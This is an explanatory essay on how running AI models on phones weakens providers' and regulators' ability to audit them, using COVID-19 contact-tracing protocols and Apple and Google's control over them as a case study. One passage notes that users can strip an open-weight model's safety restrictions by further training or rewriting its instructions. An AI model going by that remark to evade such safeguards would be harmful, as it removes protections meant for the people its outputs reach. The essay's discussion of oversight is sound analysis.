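# Privacy and Auditability in the Oversight of On-Device AI

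## What changes for oversight when AI runs on a phone instead of a server?

On-device AI runs on the processor of the user's own phone, computer or other device. Most people first used today's AI through an app or web page that sent their requests to a data center, where a company's machines computed the answers and sent them back. On-device models are smaller than the models in data centers and usually less capable, but they work without a network connection, they save the developer the cost of a server, and the user's words can stay on the device.

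Privacy is a large part of the appeal of on-device AI, but it also makes oversight harder. In *Local AI Governance*, Sokhansanj (2025) reviewed the AI policy literature and found that much of it assumes AI runs in data centers, where a provider can monitor use and enforce limits. When a model runs on a phone, the model's developer may never learn that a user made a request. This weakens auditability, the ability of someone other than the operator to establish what a system did and whether claims about it are true.

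### One request by two routes

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's messages. If a cloud service handles the request, the app sends the prompt (the messages and the instruction) to the provider's server, usually under the user's account. The model then writes the summary, or output. A safety classifier, a separate program that scores text for signs of forbidden use, may check both the prompt and the output. The provider can log all of this.

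Providers differ in what they keep and for how long. OpenAI tells developers who build on its models that its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs for up to 30 days by default. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company saves Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and human reviewers read some of them. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps Claude conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven years.

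On an Android phone, the same request can go to AICore, a system service that runs Google's small Gemini Nano model. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, personal data in such tasks never goes to the cloud or to Google. Google also tells developers that AICore isolates each request, stores no record of the input or output, and has no direct access to the internet. The safety checks are also on the phone, inside AICore, according to a diagram from Google (2024).

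| Step | What a cloud provider can see | What Google can see of a request to AICore |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Usually, which account sent the request | Nothing: the request reaches no server that could link it to an account |
| Prompt | The full text | Nothing: the text stays on the phone |
| Output | The full text, which its own machines wrote | Nothing: the summary stays on the phone |
| Safety-classifier result | The score, which OpenAI may log and Anthropic keeps for flagged chats | No text to set beside the result, because AICore keeps none |
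| Log | A record of the chat, which Google keeps for anything from 72 hours to indefinitely, depending on the user's settings | No stored record of the input or output |

The contrast is less clear in practice because some cloud customers can keep their text out of the logs. OpenAI offers this to approved businesses under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI previewed an automated system that looks for abuse across several sessions without showing staff the prompts. But a cloud provider that chooses to see less can reverse that choice, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, with notice, to investigate severe risks.

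On the phone, Google's promise covers AICore but not the app that called it. The messaging app already has the messages and receives the summary, and it may send either to its own servers. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) argue more generally that running a model locally determines where the computation happens, but not who gathered the data, what the device keeps, or where the results go. They both work for Google. They compared designs by Apple, Google and Microsoft using public documents and did not test any device, so their paper is better evidence of what the companies have documented than of how the phones behave.

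The vendor still knows which model it shipped and can run an identical copy in its own laboratory on messages its staff have written. As a crude safeguard for updates, an Android phone also keeps the old model beside the new one for up to three days, so that it can revert if the new version hits an error. This safeguard presumably catches crashes, but a fluent summary that reverses a message's meaning would probably not trigger it.

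### Four arrangements that go by similar names

The simplest arrangement is a vendor's model built into the operating system. The vendor chooses the model, ships it, updates it and adds filters around it. In late 2026, such models are common on expensive phones. Apple has two, one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and one with 20 billion for its most capable hardware. The larger model fits on a consumer device because it is kept in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. On Android, Google (2026) reported in the spring that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices. Google lists proofreading, transcription, translation, suggested replies, summaries of recordings and scam detection among the features that AICore supports. The Pixel 11 phones, introduced in August (Boone and Rathi, 2026), run the latest version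 of Gemini Nano.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once a user installs it, the developer may have no further contact with the software. Sokhansanj describes how quickly it became practical to run such models at home. The full version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, needs several servers, but people soon shrank it by storing its parameters at lower precision, and the reduced versions ran on high-end home computers. Users can also get around such a model's safety restrictions by training it further or rewriting its standing instructions.

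The same model can run both inside Google's AICore and outside it. Gemma 4 is an open model, and *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes it as the foundation of the next built-in Gemini Nano. For oversight, who controls the software around the model therefore matters more than which model it is. Google can update or filter the copy inside AICore, but not a copy that somebody has downloaded and modified.

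Some phones send harder requests to a private cloud, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose servers the vendor has built so that it cannot read what passes through them. Apple explains in privacy terms dated September 14, 2026 that the phone itself decides which notifications deserve priority, while requests to generate images go to the private cloud. Apple also lists summaries of missed messages as a feature but does not specify there whether they always stay on the phone. When a request leaves the phone, Apple may record the approximate size of the request and response, the feature involved, and the time taken, but it does not collect the content or link the record to an account.

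Some of what looks to the user like AI on the phone now runs in another company's data center. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple has begun to use Google Cloud for new workloads, the first time the system has run outside Apple's own data centers. In its announcement of *Private AI Compute*, a comparable service, Google promises that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google".

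Federated learning is a way of training a model rather than running one. Many devices train one shared model on their own data and send back model updates, while the data stay on the devices. The finished model might run on a phone or on a server, and a phone that runs a local model does not necessarily take part in training one. Apple states that it does not use its users' private data or their interactions to train its foundation models. Federated learning hides the training data from the developer, whereas a built-in model hides the requests and the answers.

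### Failure and misuse

Both failures and misuse can happen out of the provider's sight. A failure is an error by the model. For example, a summary drops the word "not" from a message, and the user turns up to a cancelled dinner. Misuse is harm that the user does with the model, such as writing a message that tricks somebody into revealing a password, and it can happen even when the model is working correctly.

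They call for different oversight because the user's interests differ. Someone misled by a bad summary has good reason to complain and may agree to send the developer a report. The developer can often reproduce the mistake because it has the same model. But many people will never notice that a summary was wrong. If 140 million devices each produced one summary a day and one in a thousand misled its reader (an assumed rate, for illustration), there would be 140,000 misleading summaries a day, with no central record of any of them.

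Someone misusing a model wants to stay hidden. Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to write a fraudulent message, but not who has asked it to. In the cloud, the classifier flags misuse and the provider can suspend the account. A filter on the phone can refuse a request, but AICore handles each request separately and keeps no text, so it has no history that could reveal a pattern of attempts like those OpenAI's new system looks for across sessions. With an open-weight model, the user may also have removed the filter.

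It is hard to know how much people misuse local models. As evidence of capability, Sokhansanj cites a study in which older local models wrote election disinformation that readers could not tell from human writing in more than half of cases. He concedes that evidence on local use is limited, partly because such use is hard to trace, and that much of the case extrapolates from research on cloud models. Built-in phone models do narrow jobs such as proofreading and summarizing, so misuse is mainly a concern with open-weight models. The main concern with built-in models is failure, since millions of people use them without thinking about it.

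### Who is checking whom

"Oversight" covers at least four activities here, and a design that helps with one may obstruct another.

A developer checking whether last week's update made summaries worse across its fleet of devices needs totals and has little use for anybody's messages. Apple collects aggregate trends, including trends about content, from users who have agreed to share analytics. One way to protect such data is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person's data. Typically the system adds random noise, so that the total comes out much the same whether or not any particular person took part. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. The noise makes results less accurate, especially for rare events, and can hide a fault that affects only a handful of phones.

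Chung and Badhe propose another tool, an event record for organizations that manage many devices. It would list the software build, the region, the type of event and a coded recipient, but no message text, and analysts would compare one build with the next. They insist that a device that sends no report should count as missing, never as safe. That rule matters a good deal when devices normally send nothing. The proposal is only a specification so far, and they have not measured how well it would detect anything.

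A regulator checking the developer usually starts from the developer's own records. Google has such records for Gemini's cloud service and states that it will process them to meet an enforceable government request. A similar request about AICore could produce design documents and test results, but not the summaries that people received, because Google says it does not have them. The regulator can still buy a phone and test how the model behaves on its own examples, but this does not show what the model produced for other users.

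A user inspecting a device is in the opposite position and can see both the messages and the summary, but nothing on other phones. Apple lets users export a report of the requests that their device sent to Private Cloud Compute, but the report omits work that the local model did. Chung and Badhe add that a report after the fact does not prove that anyone warned the user beforehand.

An outsider verifying a privacy claim wants to know whether the vendor's servers can expose the data. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) and attestation can help them check. A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading its contents. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes TEEs as protecting data in use, as opposed to data in storage or crossing a network. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware that identifies the exact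 software it is running. Apple has the user's device check such a statement from its private cloud before sending a request, and lets independent experts inspect the server software.

Attestation can prove that a server is running exactly the published program, but that program can still write a false summary. Audits have similar limits. In a report that Apple (2026) published, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over provisioning Private Cloud Compute. Chung and Badhe accept the report as evidence about provisioning only, not about the AI's behavior. Google reported that an external auditor had validated the design of Private AI Compute, but left deeper independent verification for later. Successful privacy protection can also make the developer's job harder, because it hides the AI's mistakes from the server's owner along with the user's data.

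### Why contact tracing is a useful case

Contact-tracing apps raised much the same problem in 2020, without any AI. Many governments released them during the COVID-19 pandemic, using Bluetooth signals between phones to warn people who had been near someone infected. In the decentralized design that Apple and Google built into their operating systems, each phone worked out for itself whether its owner had been exposed. Health authorities had to answer for a system whose results they could not see, on terms that the two companies had largely set. Anyone who now has to oversee an AI model built into a phone is in a similar position, and because the apps have run their course, the consequences can be studied. Overseeing the model is probably harder, because an exposure warning followed a fixed rule that anyone could read, while a model's summary of someone's messages does not.

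## How did centralized and decentralized contact tracing work, and what could each authority see?

Contact tracers usually interview an infected person, ask whom they have been near, and then call those people. This method could not keep up with COVID-19 in early 2020. There were too many cases for the number of tracers, and infected people could not name strangers who had sat beside them on a train. Delay also mattered because about half of transmission happens before symptoms, according to *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020). That white paper set out DP-3T, the protocol that shaped the Apple and Google system. DP-3T's main rivals were centralized, but they and DP-3T started from the same Bluetooth technique.

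### Logging who was near whom

Bluetooth Low Energy is the short-range radio that connects phones to watches and headphones. A phone with a contact-tracing app uses it to repeatedly broadcast an identifier, a string of random-looking characters. Nearby phones with the app record the identifier, the signal strength and the date or time, but not the location.

If a phone always broadcast the same identifier, anyone with a few receivers could follow its owner around a city. The apps therefore switch to a new identifier about every 15 minutes. The phone also has to change its Bluetooth hardware address, but many models do not, so they can still be tracked even when the app changes its identifier.

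Signal strength is a rough guide to distance. In *BlueTrace*, Bay, Kek and colleagues (2020) describe the protocol behind TraceTogether, the app they built for Singapore's government. They tested popular phones and found that transmission power differed between models by as much as 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000, so they published a table of corrections. Some error is tolerable because the tracers' own rule of thumb (15 minutes within two meters) is also approximate.

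On iPhones, Apple's software kept TraceTogether from scanning properly for other phones when it ran in the background, so the app had to repeatedly remind people to leave it open on the screen. Apple and Google later lifted this restriction, but only for decentralized apps.

The designs differed in who created the identifiers and in what happened after a positive test. Suppose two strangers, Mei and Daniel, sit side by side on a train for 20 minutes on Tuesday. Mei starts coughing on Thursday and tests positive on Friday.

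### The train ride in a centralized app

In a centralized protocol, a server matches contacts and selects the people to notify. When Daniel registers with a BlueTrace app, he gives his phone number, and the server stores it with a random user ID. The server then encrypts that ID together with a start time and an expiry time to create a temporary identifier. Other phones can't decrypt the identifier because only the health authority has the key. Daniel's phone downloads these identifiers in batches so it can work offline.

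The two phones exchange identifiers on the train, and each stores the other's. Singapore's reference software keeps these records for 21 days. The authority has no record of the encounter until somebody tests positive.

On Friday an official asks Mei to upload her log and gives her a code to authorize it. The log contains the identifiers her phone received, including Daniel's. The server decrypts Daniel's identifier, checks that Mei's phone recorded it before it expired, and looks up his phone number. It also filters out encounters that were too short or too distant. A human tracer, who has interviewed Mei about where she went, then decides whether the train ride counts and calls Daniel.

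Bay and colleagues wanted a person to make that decision because a short meeting in a stuffy room can be riskier than a long one outdoors, and Bluetooth cannot detect the setting. They also thought centralization would help the authority learn about the epidemic and the app. Even routine downloads of identifiers would show how many people were using the app.

After the upload, the authority has a list of Mei's encounters, with times, durations and phone numbers. Daniel is on the list even though he has not tested positive. When other passengers upload their logs, the authority can combine the lists into part of a contact graph, a map in which each point is a person and each line is a meeting.

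Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), a consortium announced on April 1, 2020, at first covered both centralized and decentralized protocols. Its German centralized protocol, NTK, worked much like BlueTrace, with a server that issued identifiers, matched them and sent alerts.

A second centralized candidate, ROBERT, kept the server but was meant to reduce what its operator could find out. *ROBERT*, by the French institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, assumes an "honest-but-curious" authority, which follows the protocol but may study any data it receives. The server gives Daniel's phone a permanent pseudonym and is not supposed to store his number. After Mei's test, her phone separately sends each identifier it has received, through a channel meant to hide the sender, so that the operator cannot tell that one person sent them all. Daniel's phone regularly queries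 the server, which replies only whether he is at risk. France launched its StopCovid app on this protocol in June 2020.

ROBERT's operator can still decrypt any identifier into a pseudonym. Daniel stays anonymous only if the operator does not link that pseudonym to him, for example through his internet address. Troncoso and colleagues argued that the safeguards were ineffective and that the server's operator could still reconstruct the graph. An outsider could not easily settle the matter by reading the published source code. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022) examined it in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* but could not be sure that the French server was running it.

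### The train ride in a decentralized app

In a decentralized protocol, each phone does its own matching, and the server only distributes the keys of infected users. The DP-3T researchers, led by Carmela Troncoso at the Swiss university EPFL, began under PEPP-PT but left in April 2020, complaining that it was not transparent. They published three versions of their protocol. The simplest, called the low-cost design, works as follows.

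Mei's phone starts with a random secret key. Each day it replaces the key with a new one, which it calculates from the old:

SK(t+1) = H(SK(t))

SK(t) is the key for day t, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who has Tuesday's key can therefore work out Wednesday's and Thursday's, but not Monday's.

The phone then derives the day's identifiers (EphIDs) from the day's key:

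EphID(1) || EphID(2) || … || EphID(n) = PRG(PRF(SK(t), "broadcast key"))

The inner step, a pseudorandom function (PRF), combines the key with a fixed public phrase. Its output looks random to anyone without the key. The outer step, a pseudorandom generator (PRG), stretches that output into a long string, which the phone cuts into 16-byte identifiers. The sign || means the identifiers are joined end to end. If the phone uses each identifier for L minutes, it needs n = (24 × 60)/L of them a day, or 96 when L is 15. It broadcasts them in random order, so someone with only the key cannot tell which identifier was used at which time of day.

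On the train, Daniel's phone stores Mei's identifier, the signal strength and the date. After her test, the health authority authorizes an upload. Her phone sends the server the key and date for Tuesday, the first day she was probably contagious. One key is enough because other phones can calculate the later ones from it. Her phone then replaces the old key with a new random one. Otherwise, anyone who had downloaded the old key could recognize her phone the following week.

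Daniel's phone periodically downloads the keys of newly diagnosed users. It recalculates all the identifiers that Mei's phone could have broadcast on each day and compares them with its own log. A match counts only if the phone recorded the identifier on the right day and before the server published the key. Without that check, a prankster could regenerate Mei's identifiers from the published key and broadcast them in a crowd. The phone uses the signal strengths and the number of matches to estimate how long Daniel was exposed and how closely. If the estimate exceeds the health authority's threshold, the phone warns him. The authority finds out about Daniel only if he contacts it.

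Mei's upload contains nothing about Daniel or anyone else she met. The white paper therefore treats the server as untrusted for privacy. Somebody who seized it would get the keys of infected users but none of their contacts. The connection itself could still reveal that a user is infected, since only infected people have a reason to upload, so the design has every phone send fake uploads from time to time. *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective by members of the group, reports that this fake traffic was hard to get right and that most apps also trusted the servers not to log internet addresses alongside the keys.

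Another weakness of the low-cost design is that once Mei's key is public, anyone can tell that all her identifiers since Tuesday came from one phone. The "unlinkable" version avoids this by using a separate random seed for every identifier, which also lets Mei leave out the identifiers from, say, Monday morning. But it requires phones to download far more data. For Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases in a day, the team calculated a daily download of about 17 megabytes per phone, compared with 0.19 megabytes for the low-cost design.

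### What GAEN changed

Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) is similar to DP-3T, but uses a new random key each day instead of the chain of hashes. Mei would upload a separate key for each day she might have been contagious, and no one could tell from the keys that they came from the same phone. The DP-3T team had designed something similar, but recommended changing the seed every two to four hours. They thought a whole-day key was a smaller improvement on their simplest version.

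Moving the protocol into the operating system mattered more in practice. The operating system now broadcast, logged and matched identifiers, and the health authority's app received only the results. This made Bluetooth more dependable and kept apps from reading the identifiers the phone had collected. It also limited epidemiologists to the calculations that Apple and Google's interface allowed. Experts in several countries, including Switzerland and Spain, wanted to add up a user's exposure over a whole day. The interface's first version did not permit this, so their apps had to query the system repeatedly, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours until a later version fixed the problem.

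Each country using GAEN had to build its own server and its own way of checking that an upload came from an infected person. Troncoso and colleagues report that by 2022, more than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas used GAEN, with at least 90 million downloads.

### Who could learn what

The table assumes that everyone follows the protocol unless it mentions an attack.

| Observer | BlueTrace | ROBERT | DP-3T (low-cost) and GAEN |
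|---|---|---|---|
| Server operator: contact graph | The encounters of each diagnosed user who uploads, tied to phone numbers | Pseudonyms of people at risk; links between people if the operator can trace the anonymous uploads | No contacts, only the keys of diagnosed users who upload |
| Server operator: number of people notified | Available, because the authority selects and calls them | Available, because the server calculates each user's risk | Not available, because each phone decides for itself |
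| Health authority | The same as the server operator, since it holds the decryption key | Who tested positive, plus whatever the server operator shares | Who tested positive, plus any contacts who come forward |
| Other users | That they were exposed; by using extra accounts, possibly to whom | The same | That they were exposed; with a modified app or phone, the time of the encounter and so possibly to whom |
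| Bluetooth eavesdropper | Changing identifiers that only the holder of the server's key can link | The same | The same for most users, but identifiers of diagnosed users become linkable: over the whole contagious period in DP-3T, within each day in GAEN |

A health authority that used GAEN could set the threshold for a warning without knowing how many warnings it would produce. Apple and Google later partly addressed this with ENPA, an add-on that gave authorities totals.

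Morio and colleagues built mathematical models of ROBERT, DP-3T and Germany's GAEN app, and used a program called Tamarin to check whether attackers could trigger false warnings. They found 27 patterns of attack and concluded that ROBERT was the most exposed to mass false alarms. An attacker who controlled ROBERT's server could alert any phone, whereas in the decentralized systems the victim's phone had to have picked up a matching Bluetooth signal first.

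They also give the example of a group of pranksters, one of whom tests positive. Under DP-3T's strictest upload check, the group can alert only people who met the infected member. In the German app, the group can instead alert the contacts of whichever member met the most people, and in ROBERT it can alert everyone whom any member met. The German app allows this because its upload check is weaker than the one DP-3T had specified. GAEN left that check to each country.

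### Vaudenay's objection

Serge Vaudenay, a cryptographer at the same university as Troncoso, thought supporters of the decentralized approach were overselling their design. In April 2020, he warned in *Analysis of DP3T* (Vaudenay, 2020) that it could expose sick people who reported their diagnosis. A month later, he compared the two approaches in *Centralized or Decentralized?* (Vaudenay, 2020) and found neither acceptable. A malicious authority could identify any user of a centralized system, while anyone could try to identify the ill users of a decentralized one, because those users' keys were public.

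Vaudenay gives the example of a hotel that puts a Bluetooth receiver at its front desk. The receiver stores each guest's identifier next to the name on the booking. Later the hotel downloads the published keys and finds out which guests were infected, and it could sell the list to an insurer. Nobody would notice, because every phone downloads the keys.

An attacker can do something similar in a centralized system by registering a dummy account, using it only near one person, and waiting for an alert. But the operator can make accounts hard to create, and ROBERT deactivates an account once it has received an alert, so an attacker with a thousand dummy accounts can identify at most a thousand infected people.

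He also called the claim that centralized systems reveal the contact graph exaggerated. In ROBERT, even an operator who had broken the anonymous channel would learn only the links between people who had reported and the contacts they had uploaded, though he still considered that "scary enough".

Vaudenay also argues that rational users who care a great deal about privacy would report infections less often under the decentralized design. They may prefer to install a decentralized app because it exposes little while they are well. If they fall ill, however, reporting through that app means publishing their keys to the world, while reporting through a centralized one means sending a list to the health authority. He presents this as a proof, but it depends on assumptions about what people fear, and he had no data on whether real users thought this way.

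In the May 25 version of their white paper, Troncoso and colleagues conceded that a skilled user with a modified app could work out when they had been near an infected person. They argued that any system that warns people of exposure reveals some information, and that an attacker would also need to know who was there at the time. Friends and relatives would normally tell each other about a diagnosis anyway, and passing strangers are hard to name, but the team accepted that people such as supermarket cashiers and fellow commuters were at some risk. The unlinkable version would reduce the risk, and so would running the protocol inside the operating system, as GAEN does, or in a trusted execution environment on the phone. They added that secretly identifying patients would probably break data-protection law.

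This answer is reasonable for strangers on a train, but it works less well for the hotel, which has its guests' names and uses its own receiver. The guests' main remaining protection is the law. Vaudenay had made a similar point about centralized systems, where mostly legal safeguards stop an authority from misusing its key. The designs differ in whom the law has to restrain and in how many people are harmed if it fails. A leaked server key could expose every user, while an attack on the published keys can expose only those who tested positive and reported it.

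### Police access in Singapore

Vaudenay also imagined a burglary in which a Bluetooth sensor picks up the burglar's identifier. If the police searched suspects' phones for it, he thought decentralized apps would help them more, because the phone keeps the material to recreate its old identifiers for about two weeks, while a centralized app erases each identifier after use. But if the health authority cooperates, a centralized system helps the police more, since the authority can decrypt the identifier and name a suspect.

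Singapore's government had assured the public that it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations under their general powers. Troncoso and colleagues cite this as a case of scope creep, the gradual reuse of a system for purposes its users did not agree to. BlueTrace's encryption could not prevent this because the state held the key, and the encryption was meant only to keep outsiders from reading the identifiers.

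After a public outcry, Singapore's parliament passed a law in February 2021 that restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. A later parliament could widen that access again, whereas a DP-3T server has no list of contacts to hand over under any law. A phone can still hold evidence, but the police would have to obtain the phone itself.

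### The same data for two purposes

The DP-3T team at first included an option for users to share data with epidemiologists. Fraunhofer AISEC, which had helped design the rival protocol ROBERT, examined DP-3T in *Pandemic Contact Tracing Apps* (2020). According to Vaudenay, the study showed that this option would disclose part of the contact graph. The May 25 white paper dropped the option and listed epidemiological research among the things the system was not designed to do. The team argued that it was the wrong time to combine an untested technology with a research project, and that Bluetooth records could not show who had infected whom.

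That last point is true of a single encounter, but many encounters together could still be informative. A researcher estimating how often a 20-minute train ride spreads the virus would want to know whether Mei and Daniel sat together, for how long, and whether Daniel later tested positive. With enough records like that, a health authority could learn which contacts are dangerous and whether its warnings go to the right people, but it would also have a map of who met whom.

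## Who decided which contact-tracing design countries could use?

In the spring of 2020, several European governments were willing to hold such a map to get the data. But their apps had to work on iPhones, which gave Apple a say in the decision.

### The Bluetooth restriction

A contact-tracing app has to send and receive Bluetooth signals all day, even when the phone is locked. Apple limits apps' use of Bluetooth in the background, as Singapore had found with TraceTogether. MacRumors' *Germany Now Favors Apple-Google Contact Tracing API Over Home-Grown Solution* describes this limit as an intentional security feature. The limit makes sense because a shop or an advertiser could otherwise use background Bluetooth to track customers.

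Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023), in *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2*, explain that under this restriction an iPhone running an app in the background could exchange signals with an Android phone but not with another iPhone. If two iPhone owners sat side by side with their phones in their pockets, neither phone would record the contact. According to Troncoso and colleagues, Apple's location software allowed much more Bluetooth activity in the background, but only with Apple's proprietary iBeacon signals, which ruled out exchanges with Android phones.

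Apple started work on its own system in mid-March. A small team began the project under the code name "Bubble", and Google had joined by the end of the month, according to a CNBC report quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2020). The companies announced their plan on April 10. GAEN would be exempt from the background restriction, but only decentralized apps could use it.

Apple could have removed the obstacle without choosing a protocol. Masel and colleagues point out that it could have let iPhones reach each other in the background, as they already reached Android phones, and developers could then have used any protocol. Apple could presumably have limited that permission to health authorities' apps, as it did with GAEN, so the security concern does not explain why Apple tied the fix to a particular design.

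### Germany, France and the UK

Germany gave way first. On Friday, April 24, its government still backed the centralized approach of PEPP-PT, which needed Apple to change the iPhone's settings. On Sunday, two ministers announced a "strongly decentralised" app instead. MacRumors, relaying a Reuters report, cited a senior government source who said there was no alternative once Apple had refused to change the settings. The government was also under pressure from scientists, who had attacked the centralized plan as a tool of mass surveillance.

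France asked Apple to lift the restriction, but Apple did not. Sharon (2020) reports in *Blind-sided by privacy?* that French officials looked for workarounds, but the companies replied that they would work only with decentralized technology. In early May the digital minister, Cédric O, complained on television that Apple could have helped the French app work better on iPhones and had chosen not to. France launched its centralized app anyway. The European Commission warned that the app would be hard to connect to other countries' apps, and Sharon notes that the press portrayed France as caring less about privacy than the companies did. France later turned from Bluetooth toward presence tracing, in which people register their visits to places such as restaurants and get a warning if an infected person was there.

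The UK tested its centralized app on the Isle of Wight, then spent about a month comparing it with the Apple and Google system. The results below come from the BBC's *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model*.

| Test | Centralized NHS app | Apple and Google system |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby Android phones detected | About 75% | 99% |
| Nearby iPhones detected | 4% | 99% |
| Distance estimates | Worked well | Weaker: sometimes could not tell a phone in a pocket 1 meter away from one in a hand 3 meters away |

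On June 18, 2020, the UK government dropped its design. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told reporters, "Our app won't work because Apple won't change that system." He also criticized Apple and Google's distance estimates. The government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* described problems with both systems but judged that an app built on GAEN was more likely to overcome them. That app reached the public in England and Wales in September.

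The 4% figure is very weak evidence about centralized matching, because the trial compared an app that Apple restricted with a system that it did not restrict. Phones have to detect each other before a server can match anything, so with Apple's permission the same app would presumably have detected iPhones about as well as GAEN did. Apple's restriction does not explain all of the app's failures, however, since the app also missed a quarter of Android phones. Michael Veale, a member of the DP-3T group, called the switch welcome but "heavily and unnecessarily delayed". Germany had made the same decision almost two months earlier.

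Some governments managed without the companies' help, though this was harder for countries with many iPhones. India could use ordinary Bluetooth because so few Indians have iPhones. Singapore kept BlueTrace because it thought GAEN would be less useful to epidemiologists. BlueTrace's developers eventually found a way for iPhones to detect each other in the background if an Android phone with the app was nearby, and the government gave Bluetooth fobs to people who could not take part by phone. Australia based its national app on Singapore's, but the app languished, and the states relied on check-ins at venues.

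### Control after the first choice

The companies' control also extended to apps that did not use GAEN. CoEpi, an American app, was meant to use ordinary Bluetooth to warn people based on reported symptoms. Masel and colleagues recount that Apple rejected it from the App Store because no public health body was involved, and suggested finding a city or county to support it. The developers got a county in Washington State to endorse it, but Apple rejected it again. Apple's representatives mentioned unwritten rules and a wish to avoid "competing" approaches.

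Governments that accepted GAEN also had to accept many epidemiological decisions built into its interface. Until version 1.6, GAEN did not add up a day's exposure, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours in the Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps. GAEN's first version also capped the exposure it reported at 30 minutes, and it let an infected person's app grade each day's infectiousness on eight levels. Version 2 removed the cap but cut the levels to two, and German developers had to repurpose other fields in the data to get six.

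To prevent one kind of false alarm, early versions also withheld each day's key until the day was over, so someone who tested positive on Friday could not upload Friday's key that afternoon. Most apps sent it in a second upload the next day without asking the user again. Troncoso and colleagues warn that an attacker could misuse the authorization for the second upload to submit false keys, which could cause another kind of false alarm.

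*Just Plain Dumb?* (Ray, 2021) describes the conditions the companies published in May 2020: a health authority had to build or sponsor the app, the app could not collect location data even if the user agreed, and each American state could have only one app. The one-app rule was a poor fit for countries where local bodies ran contact tracing. American counties and Swiss cantons, for example, had to hand out the codes that authorized uploads, but a higher level of government had designed the app.

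The ban shut out MIT researchers who had planned to combine Bluetooth with satellite positioning in a system called Safe Paths. A user who tested positive could review their recent movements with a contact tracer, delete any places they wanted to keep private, and share the rest. The health authority would have kept only anonymous, combined data. The head of a company that worked on Safe Paths told Ray that the April 10 announcement alone had slowed or stopped the system's introduction in several communities.

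### The blocked NHS update

The best-documented refusal came in April 2021, when Apple and Google blocked an update to the NHS Covid app. People in England and Wales could already use the app to scan a code at a pub or restaurant, and the phone kept a list of their visits. If local officials flagged a venue as a hotspot, every phone checked its own list. The update would have asked infected users to upload their lists, so that the system could advise other visitors to book a test once several people from the same place had tested positive. It was due on April 8, four days before English pubs could reopen outdoors, according to Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?*

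Apple and Google blocked an update to the NHS COVID-19 app. ITPro's *Apple and Google block NHS COVID-19 app update* quotes their rule against sharing "location data from the user's device" with a public health authority. Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing* that the health department called the update's upload feature "delayed" and said that talks with its partners continued. Scotland had avoided the problem by putting venue check-ins in a separate app.

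A health authority could still obtain the list under the rule. Masel and colleagues point out that the companies allowed users to read it to a human contact tracer over the phone but would not allow a button that sent it. The companies also made New Zealand change an app that already had such an upload. In Germany they approved an automated check-in designed never to reveal identities, but most German states required venues to record who had visited, so few places could rely on it.

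### A proposal to share more, with consent

James Petrie, who co-wrote the 2023 retrospective, proposed a smaller change. When Mei, one of the two passengers on the train, tests positive, her key triggers a warning on Daniel's phone, but the operating system hides which key it was. Petrie wanted to let Daniel upload that key if he later tested positive too. The server could then treat Mei as more infectious on the day of the train ride and send stronger warnings to the other people she had met. If Mei and Daniel both chose to give their names, contact tracers could interview them and look for where the outbreak had started.

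Masel and colleagues say Apple rejected the idea "out of hand" as a threat to privacy. They object that users would lose privacy only by their own choice. But Daniel's upload would also reveal that Mei had probably infected somebody, and she had agreed only to warn people. Apple could have met this concern by requiring her consent too.

Their account is valuable because several of them dealt with the companies directly, and some of what they report was not public before. It is also one-sided. Some of them worked on the Singaporean and Indian apps, two own shares in a company that distributed a GAEN app, and Apple's version of these conversations is missing.

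The companies also decided when to end the system, and shut it down in September 2023. Most European countries had suspended their apps in the first half of 2022, so the practical loss was probably small. But a health authority that wanted to continue could not have kept GAEN running without the companies.

### Did privacy hide a transfer of power?

Sharon, a philosopher, published her criticism in July 2020, before most of these refusals. Her first premise, taken from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, is that in a just society an advantage in one sphere of life should not turn into power in another. She accepts that Apple and Google earned their advantage in digital technology legitimately. But she argues that contact tracing belongs partly to medicine, where epidemiologists' expertise should count, and partly to politics, where decision-makers should answer to voters. In her view,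 the companies used their control of phones to set the conditions under which apps could exist, and so gained power in two spheres where they had no right to it. She adds that the public debate missed this because it focused on privacy, where the companies did well.

Later events support Sharon's view that the companies had power over contact-tracing design. The two companies rejected the NHS update, although an elected government wanted the change and users were free to refuse it. But she probably goes too far in suggesting that the companies overrode sovereign states in determining the path. France and Singapore took a different one, and Sharon acknowledges that activists, academics and European Union bodies had campaigned for decentralized apps.

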